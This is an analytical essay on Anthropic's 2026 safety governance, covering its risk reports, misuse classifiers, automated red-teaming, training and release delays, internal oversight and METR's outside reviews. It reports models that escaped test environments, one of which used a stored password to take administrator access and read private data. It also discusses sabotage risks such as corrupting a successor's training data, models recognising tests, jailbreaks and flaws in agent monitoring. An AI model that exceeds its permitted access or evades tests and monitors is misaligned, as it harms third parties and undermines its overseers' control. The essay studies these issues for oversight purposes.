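The February report is unusually specific about who could use the models without classifiers. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Anthropic would also serve any number of US government users on secret networks, where the government does the vetting. But Anthropic published this while the contractors' classifiers were still off, and there were about five times as many contractors as exemptions for the life sciences company.

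The Risk Report published in August raised the rating for the same weapons risk from "very low" to "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the change followed the disclosure of the classifier gap. This correction shows that Anthropic will revise a favourable finding when new facts come out. But the ratings have no numbers attached, and Anthropic had not said in advance which facts would change them.

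Anthropic has to argue differently about misaligned models, because a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens won't stop a model from sabotaging research. Anthropic (2025) first made a full argument in a pilot report on Opus 4. METR and an internal team reviewed the report, and Anthropic noted that no decision under its policy yet depended on it.

In February 2026 Anthropic made the argument for Opus 4.6 in four steps. Experience with earlier models and with training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Tests found none. The model was not capable enough to fool those tests. It also had limited ability to reason without leaving a visible trace or to carry out long tasks alone. Anthropic then considered eight ways the model might do serious damage, such as corrupting a successor's training data, and explained why the company's monitoring and the model's weaknesses made each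 one unlikely.

This comes closer to a proper safety case than a single score does, because a critic can see which step to attack. The third step looks the most fragile, since the second depends on it and later models have become better at recognising tests. Two steps rely on the model's weaknesses, so the argument will have to be replaced as models improve, even if the monitoring stays the same. By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is.

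The same applies to the classifiers. A jailbreak that preserves 69% of a model's useful detail may be harmless if the model is weak but dangerous if it is much stronger. Yet for Opus 4.6, Anthropic did not repeat the trial in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, and in February it reported the result for Opus 4 instead. It saves these expensive trials for weaker models that might not need ASL-3. That makes sense for deciding which models to protect, but it shows little about how strong the protection has to be.

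Anthropic (2026) writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it will keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is honest, and probably true of any company. But Anthropic is then promising only to maintain its effort, while the biology graduate's chances depend on how well the protections work.

### Whether automated testing beat the bounty hunters

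In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its automated attack tests had matched its bounty programme, almost three months before its deadline for this goal. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) details the comparison.

Anthropic compared the automated system's result with the best human submission on each of the eight bounty questions, for each of three generations of its deployed classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and drew one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

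Luck is an unlikely explanation. Each question appears three times, so the 24 contests are not fully independent. But even if they count as only eight independent contests, an evenly matched system would win all eight about once in 256 attempts. The comparison was also harder for the system because it faced the best human submission each time.

The larger doubt is whether this was the right comparison, because the goal was to match the *collective* abilities of hundreds of bounty hunters. Suppose the hunters find 20 different weaknesses, and the automated system finds one other that works better than any of them. The system would win the contest, but it would show Anthropic only one of the 21 weaknesses a defender needs to know about. The system might also do worse on questions outside the eight it was tested on.

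Anthropic both set the goal and graded the result. The announcement leaves out the scores, how many different weaknesses each side found, and whether the automated system had information about the classifiers that the bounty hunters lacked. Anthropic plans to publish a fuller account.

The result also measures how good the tester is, which is different from how good the safeguards are. If the best human submissions were harmless fragments, the system could have won by finding slightly better fragments. If they were complete answers, the system had beaten the deployed classifiers within two days. Either would have met the goal, but the second would suggest that the classifiers were weak.

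A strong automated tester could still make future adequacy findings much more convincing, because it would put classifiers through a harder test. Anthropic could state beforehand how much dangerous detail the tester may extract in 48 hours before a release must be delayed, and let an outside team choose new questions and grade the answers.

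## The halts and delays Anthropic has made

In 2026 Anthropic chose to stop or delay part of its work at least six times, and in November it introduced a waiting period for future models. The US government imposed one further stop. Anthropic's own decisions count against the claim that it never rules against itself, though the halts and delays differ greatly in what Anthropic gave up and what they protected against.

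| What stopped | For how long | What prompted it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos | February to June | Its skill at cyberattacks | Anthropic |
| Access to Fable 5 | About 18 days from 12 June | Apparently, fears that jailbreaks could defeat its safeguards | US government |
| Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models | From 23 July, with no end date given by 31 August | Models had broken into real systems | Anthropic |
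| Riskier reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks in the summer | The same break-ins | Anthropic |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While Anthropic tested it further | Unfinished monitoring and controls | Anthropic |
| General release of new frontier models | Until the classifiers improve | Classifiers below the standard Anthropic wanted | Anthropic |
| Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Security of the weights, and alignment | Anthropic |
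| Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days | Concern about runaway self-improvement | Anthropic |

The Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't seem to have required any of the steps that Anthropic chose to take. Its general pause rule ended on 24 February. The Mythos delay may have started before then, but the other steps came later. None of the policy's thresholds in force that year concerned cyberattacks.

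### Mythos, February to June

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed Mythos in April but kept it from the public, partly because it thought the model too dangerous to release. Mythos was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. In an October post on X, quoted by the technology blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that the delay lasted from February to June and that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

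The delay ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had held back a dangerous model until it thought it had the protections to sell it widely, which is roughly what a pause rule is meant to achieve.

It is harder to tell how much of the four months was a sacrifice. Anthropic would have needed some of that time anyway to test the model and prepare it for customers. If that work takes two months, the decision added only two more. Danger was also only part of the reason for the delay. Amodei published his estimate of the delay's cost months afterwards, in what Tech Trenches calls a defensive post.

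Anthropic held back only the general release of Mythos. Thieves could still have tried to steal the weights, and by June Anthropic had a slightly stronger version, Mythos 5. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, even though the model was not generally available.

### Fable 5, stopped from outside

The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after Anthropic released it, and the suspension lasted about 18 days. *AISN #75* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, names the government in its headline. The week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release.

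The newsletter also explains why officials might have worried. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the version without safeguards, too great a cyber risk to release to the public. If people could easily jailbreak Fable 5, they would get much of what Anthropic had withheld.

The 18 days are therefore not evidence that Anthropic is willing to halt, and they don't count among its pauses. Anthropic had judged the safeguards good enough to release the model. The government either disagreed or wasn't sure, and it acted without waiting for Anthropic to find its own safeguards inadequate. This doesn't show the government was right, because the newsletter's argument depends on how easy the jailbreaks really were. But it is an exception to the premise that nobody else corrects Anthropic in time.

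In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, similarly thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has its decisions forced by events in ways that are not obvious. Fable 5 is an obvious case of a forced decision. It is less clear whether events forced the halts that followed in the summer.

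### The summer break-ins

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. On 30 July it disclosed that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The dates suggest that OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to look for similar ones, although Anthropic still had to carry out the review and publish the results.

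NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic gave more detail about the failures in its share prospectus. Four models got out of their test environments, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an error in tests with an outside partner left the environment connected to the internet. One of them, an early version, kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, used it to become an administrator on someone else's system, changed the settings and accessed a person's private data. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade human oversight.

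Anthropic responded with two main halts. It stopped the outside evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, and an environment is the setting it works in, such as a computer with tools and files. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in training unreleased models. The prospectus mentions only the higher-risk environments, so Anthropic may well have kept training the same models in safer ones.

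The halt to evaluations kept Claude from breaking into anyone else's systems during a test, but it also meant that outsiders learned less about what the next models could do. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reports that Anthropic's own tests stopped only briefly, resuming after initial measures such as finding and fixing weaknesses in its isolated test environments. In its post of 31 August, Anthropic did not say when the outside tests would resume. If a company stops testing a model while it continues to develop it, and does not resume the tests before release, it should have paused development instead.

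Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped work on new features. Each team had to meet security exit criteria before its members could return to their old jobs, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Of the steps taken in 2026, this comes closest to a condition set in advance, because the engineers' return depended on meeting criteria rather than on how much time had passed. But Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided when the teams had met them.

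Anthropic was slow to describe all this as a pause. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic had said in response that its own guardrails prevented the sort of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic disclosed its halts 12 days later. When it responded to OpenAI, it had already stopped the outside evaluations, and its training pause had probably begun too, since it lasted several weeks. Anthropic might reply that its pause was narrower than OpenAI's and that the cause was bad test environments rather than bad models. Still, its mid-August statement gave a misleading picture of what was happening inside the company.

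### The November delays

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes four separate restrictions, which several headlines confused with one another. The six-week restriction applies to pretraining. The hold on general release has a condition for ending but no end date, as did the limit on using one model inside the company. The 14-day wait is a rule for future models.

The hold on release matters most for the argument about self-judgement, because Anthropic delayed some launches after judging its own safeguards inadequate. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay, in which Anthropic says its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Model X's weekly jailbreaks would have called for the same decision. The decision also went further than the policy, which promises only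 classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, whereas Anthropic now wanted better classifiers for stronger models.

Anthropic still released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The hold may have begun after that, or it may cover only more capable models. Either would fit what Amodei wrote, but customers might not have noticed any pause that autumn.

Anthropic kept one frontier model from full use by its own staff while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. This precaution is more relevant to misalignment than a delayed launch is. Unlike a delayed launch, it also means that Anthropic's researchers have to work without their best tool.

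Amodei's main reasons for delaying pretraining are to make Anthropic's model weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment. He writes in his essay that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is moving more than 100 further employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and Amodei says it is typical of what AI tools now uncover across the industry, but it does suggest that Anthropic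 had a backlog of security work.

The weight security problem resembles Model X's unfinished access system, which could have led to a pause in the successor's training under version 2.2. In November Anthropic did something similar without the rule. It said that it had raised the standard for the next generation, but did not say that its security had failed ASL-3.

The promises that survive in version 3.4 did not cause the pretraining delay either. They apply only past the automated research threshold, and Anthropic had told investors about the delay before it announced that it had met that threshold. The first promise would also have needed clear evidence that no competitor was close, which would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

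### How costly the delay was

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for this reason. If Anthropic leads its nearest US competitor by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. He estimates that leading Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind, so the same delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over them.

These fractions hold only if starting training six weeks late delays the finished model by six weeks. The actual delay may be shorter, since researchers can use the time to improve the design of the training run. Anthropic can also put the idle computing power to other uses. Moving more than 100 people away from building models might slow the company down more than the later start.

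The rise in Anthropic's share price after it announced the delay is weak evidence that pausing costs the company nothing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. By the close, they had risen more than twice that. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, so funds that track them had to buy shares. Investors may have welcomed the delay, ignored it, or bought for unrelated reasons.

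The 14-day wait, which applies only when a new model "advances the frontier", is probably the least burdensome of the four restrictions. If Anthropic trained such a model every eight weeks, and each one made research 10% faster than the last, researchers would spend a quarter of their time using the previous model instead of the new one. That would slow their work by only about 2%. The wait is more useful for testing the model than for slowing research. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

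### What outsiders can check

In its criticism of the November delay, Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. A company could therefore announce a delay from a date it never expected to meet.

Outsiders can partly check the length of the delay from the announcement. A delay of exactly six weeks that ends in January must have started on or after 20 November. If Anthropic had planned to start the training run before then, the delay is longer than six weeks, which is consistent with "at least". If it had planned to start on or after that date, the run was at most ten days late when Amodei published his essay. In that case, most of the delay was still to come, and Anthropic could still shorten it without anyone outside noticing.

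The share prospectus, filed on 26 October, is better evidence. In it, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new base model by over a month while it made its weights harder to steal. This is probably the delay that Amodei described in November. NDTV and the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported it as a pause in training, but Anthropic described a later start.

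Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits. The filing also shows that the decision came before the stock market listing and at least five weeks before the essay. The decision therefore cannot have been a response to the late November rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. Nolan mentions these rumours, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

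Anthropic had different reasons for mentioning the delay in each document. In a prospectus, a company lists risks to its profits so that investors cannot later complain that they weren't warned. Anthropic warned there that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. In an essay about safety, Anthropic has reason to present the delay as a sacrifice. The two accounts agree on the main fact, which makes it more credible, but the prospectus is still Anthropic's own statement. The extract that Tech Trenches quotes gives neither the original date nor any test that Anthropic must pass before it starts training.

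There is even less to check about the 14-day wait. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, and it will often be hard to tell whether a job qualifies. Using a new model to repair the software that monitors training runs is safety work, for example, but the repaired software may also make the next run faster. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches replies that he does not say anyone will check the two weeks or publish a log. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to check the wait, if their access covers those records. Amodei writes in the essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

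Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious, because Anthropic's warnings about AI tend to come close to a product launch or a fundraising round. This argument is less convincing, and the blog partly concedes as much by admitting that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic released models in June, July, September and November 2026 and listed its shares the same year, so almost any date in the second half of the year would have been close to a commercial event.

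### Willing to delay, but not bound to

By the end of 2026, Anthropic had sometimes ruled against itself. It had kept a leading model off the market for months, decided that its own classifiers were too weak for stronger models, and told investors that it was starting a training run late. In the earlier illustration, once Anthropic had found Model X dangerous, it judged the model's safeguards inadequate half of the time. Nothing in this record suggests that half was too high.

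The record is much less informative about whether Anthropic would make a long halt. Suppose a company that would stop for years if it had to has a 90% chance of making a delay like November's, and a company that would never stop for more than a few months has a 60% chance. Someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance that Anthropic was the first kind should then raise that only to about 27%, because both kinds would probably make short delays.

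Anthropic's account of its business points towards the second kind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic must use AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals, and that it will not slow down on its own beyond accepting embedded evaluators. He also thinks the company understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies can be expected to do that in a prospectus, and Anthropic went somewhat further on its own in November than his reading suggested. But a halt of a year or more, unlike a six-week delay, would conflict directly with the plan it gave its shareholders.

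All of Anthropic's own halts also came when the missing protections looked achievable within weeks or months. Staff could patch a test environment, retrain a classifier or build a more secure cluster. The predictions that Anthropic would not pause concerned protections that might take years, and no case in 2026 tested those predictions.

A binding trigger would need a condition that Anthropic set in advance and could not waive later. The old pause rule did not meet this standard because Anthropic could always revise its commitments, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the February rewrite, points out. The November delay has no published condition. Anthropic will extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", but has not said what would satisfy it.

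Anthropic could still make January a real test. It could publish the security standard for the next training run before the run begins, give an outside team a month to try to copy the weights of an existing model, and promise not to start pretraining if the team succeeds. It could also require the Board to approve any exception. If the team copied the weights and Anthropic went ahead anyway, outsiders would at least know it had broken its promise.

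## Who inside Anthropic can question or overrule a finding

Most findings need approval only from Amodei and the RSO. Several other people see the work behind a finding, but usually after those two have decided.

| Who | What they see | When | Can they block a release? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSO | The report and the feedback on it | Before approval | Yes, by refusing to approve | No public refusal |
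| Staff who give feedback | The draft report | Before approval | No | A published review of a 2025 pilot report |
| Board | The report, the feedback and the decision | After approval | Only if marginal risk plays a major role | No public refusal |
| LTBT | The same, plus regular briefings | Mostly after approval | Only if marginal risk plays a major role | No public refusal or request for a review |
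| At least 200 employees | The full final report | After approval | No | No public case |
| Noncompliance channel | Suspected breaches of the policy | When someone reports one | Not directly | No public case |

### The RSO's two jobs

Besides approving decisions about models and interpreting the policy, the RSO proposes changes to it, checks whether major contracts comply with it and whether the work has enough resources, and receives reports that someone has broken the rules.

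The Responsible Scaling Officer's (RSO's) roles of approving decisions and interpreting the policy can conflict. If Anthropic justified releasing a model partly by pointing to a competitor's equally dangerous model, the RSO would probably decide whether that argument played a "major role", and therefore whether anyone else could veto a release the RSO wanted to approve.

Someone has to settle unclear wording, and the RSO, who runs the policy every day, may well understand its purpose best. A cautious RSO could also use this power to send every doubtful case to the Board. But the check then depends heavily on who holds the job, and Version 3.4 doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the RSO, or what happens if the RSO and Amodei disagree.

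### Staff who review a draft

Of the people in the table, only the RSO and the internal reviewers are sure to see the argument while it can still change. Amodei and the RSO must later pass the reviewers' feedback on to the Board and the LTBT, so even if the two executives reject a written objection, it still reaches people above them. However, the policy doesn't require anyone to answer or publish the objection.

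Anthropic has published one such review, of its 2025 pilot report on Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from misaligned models to be very low but not fully negligible. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed their work. By then Opus 4 had been on sale for five months, so no release depended on the review.

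Hubinger has also been blunt in public. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* reports that in September 2026, while leading a team at Anthropic, he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Since he was willing to publish that under his own name, he is probably also willing to criticise a draft.

### The Board

Outside the marginal-risk case, the Board cannot reject a Risk Report. It can presumably replace the chief executive, as most company boards can, but that would be an extreme response to a disagreement about jailbreaks.

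Its chair is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. A separate safety and risk committee has two members, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026): Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience for this job because he has spent years winning approval for medicines from regulators who can refuse it. But version 3.4 gives the committee no power of its own over findings.

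Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public purpose. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show the difference this makes. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. Anthropic's directors could likewise hold back Model X at a cost to shareholders, but they could also decide that releasing it would benefit the public more.

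### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The LTBT's main power is over who sits on the Board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but can elect and remove a majority of the directors.

The trust may not fully control that majority. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates a seventh, but it needs the consent of a Board committee that the founders are likely to control before it can appoint or remove that person. If this is right, the trustees fully control three of the seven votes. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

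The trustees have also been slow to use their power. A critic complained in 2024 that they had chosen only one director when they could have chosen three of five, and that no trustee had technical expertise in AI. The trust has since recruited Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and so has seen large institutions misjudge their own risks. Still, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and these appointments fit that view.

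This is why the powers that Anthropic gave the trustees in version 3.2, on 29 April 2026, could matter. The trustees can now ask for an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. A former judge who doesn't know how a classifier works can therefore have the argument checked by someone who does. Version 3.2 also requires Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly on training, tests and safeguards, so they may learn of a problem before Amodei and the RSO sign anything.

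Version 3.4 also requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge its conclusions. Either the Board or the LTBT can decide that too much has been left out, even if Amodei and the RSO disagree. This could soon matter because Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, although it still decides which models are past it.

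None of these powers lets the trustees stop a release while they wait for the reviewers. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, but there is no public sign that the trust asked it to.

### The employees who see the full report

Anthropic must give the final, unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received it, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says some facts are important to the assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. That is reasonable, particularly for facts about the security of the weights. But the policy doesn't say who chooses the 200 or more recipients, and a group mostly of people who worked on the report would be a much weaker check than one that included sceptics from other teams.

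Having so many readers makes it more likely that somebody will notice a serious mistake. If each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of spotting a flaw and speaking up, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But they all read the same document, so if it leaves something out, they may all miss it.

The gap in the contractors' classifiers, which affected about 133 million exchanges according to The Next Web, shows how this can happen. It was still open when Anthropic circulated its February Risk Report, which left the contractors out of its account of who could use the models without classifiers. Perhaps none of the readers knew about the contractors' setting. Someone may also have noticed the gap after reading the report and prompted the April repair, but Anthropic would have good reason to advertise that.

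### The noncompliance channel

Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose between recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. Anthropic promises to investigate, correct any breach it confirms and protect the person who reported it from retaliation.

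The Board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those Anthropic could not substantiate. It hears promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic can choose whether to tell the public about such a breach.

Anthropic revised the detailed rules for the channel in February 2026 and published them on 24 March. The revision added ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. Allowing informal questions is useful because someone who isn't sure a rule applies may hesitate to accuse a colleague of breaking it.

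When Anthropic published the policy, AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, pointed out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP and is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other reporting channels, an emergency alert for harmful uses of its products and a forum for general safety concerns. One employee wrote in an online discussion that in practice they would post in a suitable Slack channel, and that this happens occasionally.

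### Following the steps and getting the answer right

Anthropic can follow its procedures and still wrongly conclude that its safeguards are adequate. Staff could write the report on time, ask colleagues for comments and collect both signatures even though the safeguards are too weak. That would be more worrying than a procedural breach like the one in 2024, when Anthropic finished tests three days late but probably harmed nobody.

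Most of Anthropic's formal checks after approval examine whether procedure was followed, as does the yearly outside review of its compliance. For Model X, such a check would look for the draft, the feedback, the approvals and the notice to the Board. Checking the conclusion itself would involve trying to get dangerous biology answers out of the model.

The distinction between a breach of the policy and a difference of opinion is not always clear, because the policy promises some results, such as the minimum standard for classifiers. An employee with evidence that Model X's classifiers are weaker than the original ones could therefore report a breach. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to investigate the case for risk, so a report that ignored a known jailbreak might count as a breach too.

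### An employee who thinks the finding is wrong

Suppose an engineer on the classifier team thinks Model X is not safe to release. Testers still find a jailbreak every week, and she believes a biology graduate could use one before Anthropic fixes it. Six weeks before the planned release, Amodei and the RSO approve a Risk Report that calls the safeguards adequate. Everyone has followed the procedure and the report describes the jailbreaks accurately, but she thinks its conclusion is wrong.

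Her best chance to object came earlier, while colleagues were commenting on the draft. If Anthropic had asked for her view then, her objection would have gone to Amodei and the RSO, who could have delayed the release. Anthropic promises to seek "comprehensive internal feedback", but that does not guarantee it asked her.

After approval, she can read the report, argue with her colleagues, and write to Amodei or the RSO, who can change their minds. A new jailbreak that works for days at a time might persuade them, though repeating an argument they have already rejected probably wouldn't.

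The noncompliance channel is a poor fit for an employee who disagrees with a finding but cannot name a rule that anyone broke. If she reports that the classifiers have fallen below their original standard, somebody has to investigate, but the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) normally interprets that standard. She could take a complaint about the RSO's conduct to a director, though it is unclear whether "conduct" includes an honest judgement that she disagrees with.

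If the investigator finds no breach, the Board still hears about her complaint in its next quarterly update. If she files it just after an update, the Board might not hear about it for 13 weeks, and by then Model X will have been on sale for seven weeks.

The trustees could move faster by asking for an outside review if they had read her objection in the internal feedback. Reviewers usually receive the report within a week of the trustees receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments might arrive on day 37, five days before the release. That leaves the trustees almost no time to agree on a request and approve the reviewers, and it assumes the reviewers finish on time. Even if the reviewers agreed with her completely, Amodei and the RSO could go ahead with the release.

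The engineer can also speak publicly. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. She would presumably still have to keep technical secrets, and she should not publish the details of a working jailbreak, so her case could be hard to prove.

### How much the checks are worth

The engineer cannot stop the release, but these checks still have some use. Amodei and the RSO know that directors, trustees and hundreds of colleagues will read what they approve. Those readers include the people who ran the tests, so a false statement about the results would be risky. Anthropic also depends on researchers who could easily find work elsewhere, many of whom joined because they care about safety. Mowshowitz calls the company's safety culture relatively strong, though still inadequate. With such a staff and culture, a widely shared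 objection might delay a release even without a formal veto.

On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz counts the veto points for executives, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust among the parts of version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy that seem to matter most, but he doubts that anything in the policy binds Anthropic much. He seems right about the Board and the trust, because their veto applies to only one kind of argument. In ordinary cases they learn of the decision and must then choose whether to confront the people who made it. If the directors do nothing, the release goes ahead, whereas a rule requiring their approval would make them take responsibility for it.

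These checks are therefore much better at exposing a dishonest finding than at stopping an honest mistake. The engineer's case is harder for them to catch because nobody has lied. It is also more likely if Karnofsky is right that Anthropic's staff made reasonable decisions under heavy pressure.

The lack of public cases doesn't show how well the checks work. Staff may have found nothing worth reporting, resolved their concerns on Slack, or decided a formal complaint would achieve little. Anthropic already updates the Board on noncompliance reports every quarter. It could also publish how many it received and how many it upheld, without identifying anyone.

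## What outside reviewers can see, publish and stop

An outside reviewer could support the engineer who thinks Model X is unsafe, or show her that she is mistaken. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review in two cases only. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) asks for a review, which can be public or private. The second is when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

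Under that definition, if Anthropic finds that its models are below the threshold, it does not have to let anyone check that finding unless the trustees ask, no matter how much of the report it has redacted.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the August 2026 report that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had reached that conclusion itself in August, a heavily redacted report would have needed a full outside review. Anthropic had concluded the opposite, so METR probably reviewed the section only because Anthropic chose to invite it.

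Although Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, it could still argue that no model in the next report is highly capable, because the rule applies to particular models.

### The rules for a compulsory review

Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to accept its training. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the work and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also must not have relatives, partners or housemates at the company.

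Anthropic also wants reviewers with good reasons to be candid. For example, it rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on continuing to work with it and similar companies. A consultancy that earned 80% of its income from AI companies would not fit that description, though it would have an obvious reason not to upset them. The trustees must approve Anthropic's choice, so they could still reject the consultancy.

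Reviewers see almost all of the Risk Report. Anthropic can withhold passages from them to obey the law or protect its legal rights, but not just because the passages are sensitive. However, the policy does not promise reviewers access to the systems the report describes. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering follow-up questions, but this helps only if reviewers know what to ask. The February report, for example, contained nothing about the contractors whose classifiers were switched off.

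Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. Reviewers also judge the redactions, including whether any conceal the grounds for a disagreement. They must keep confidential information secret, but Anthropic promises not to restrict what else they publish, including complaints about how it treated them.

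The 30 days begin after Amodei and the RSO have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the LTBT consider the report, and may later require this. That would help the directors and trustees, but the two executives could already have decided.

The policy does not apply the conflict-of-interest rules to the outsider who checks Anthropic's procedures each year, or require Anthropic to publish the result.

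### What METR disputed and what Anthropic changed

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments before these rules existed. Its first review covered the 2025 pilot report on Opus 4. METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. The reviewers warned that their methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR reviewed a version dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to publish something close to the later one. Anthropic therefore revised its argument during the review, probably in part because of METR's comments. Besides what Anthropic supplied, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the length of task the model could complete and early results from tests it had not yet released.

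When METR reviewed the February Risk Report's account of automated research, it objected to the staff survey and to the argument built on it. Its second review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make and still reached the same unfavourable verdict. METR was judging Anthropic's argument, and could have thought it weak while also thinking the risk low.

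METR published these reviews on 8 May, and they covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had revealed the much stronger Mythos Preview a month earlier. Even a severe review of the February argument could therefore provide little evidence about Mythos Preview, the model that most needed review.

A practical test in March may have been more useful. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would do little damage depends partly on such monitoring. A reviewer who only read that argument would have been unlikely to find these vulnerabilities.

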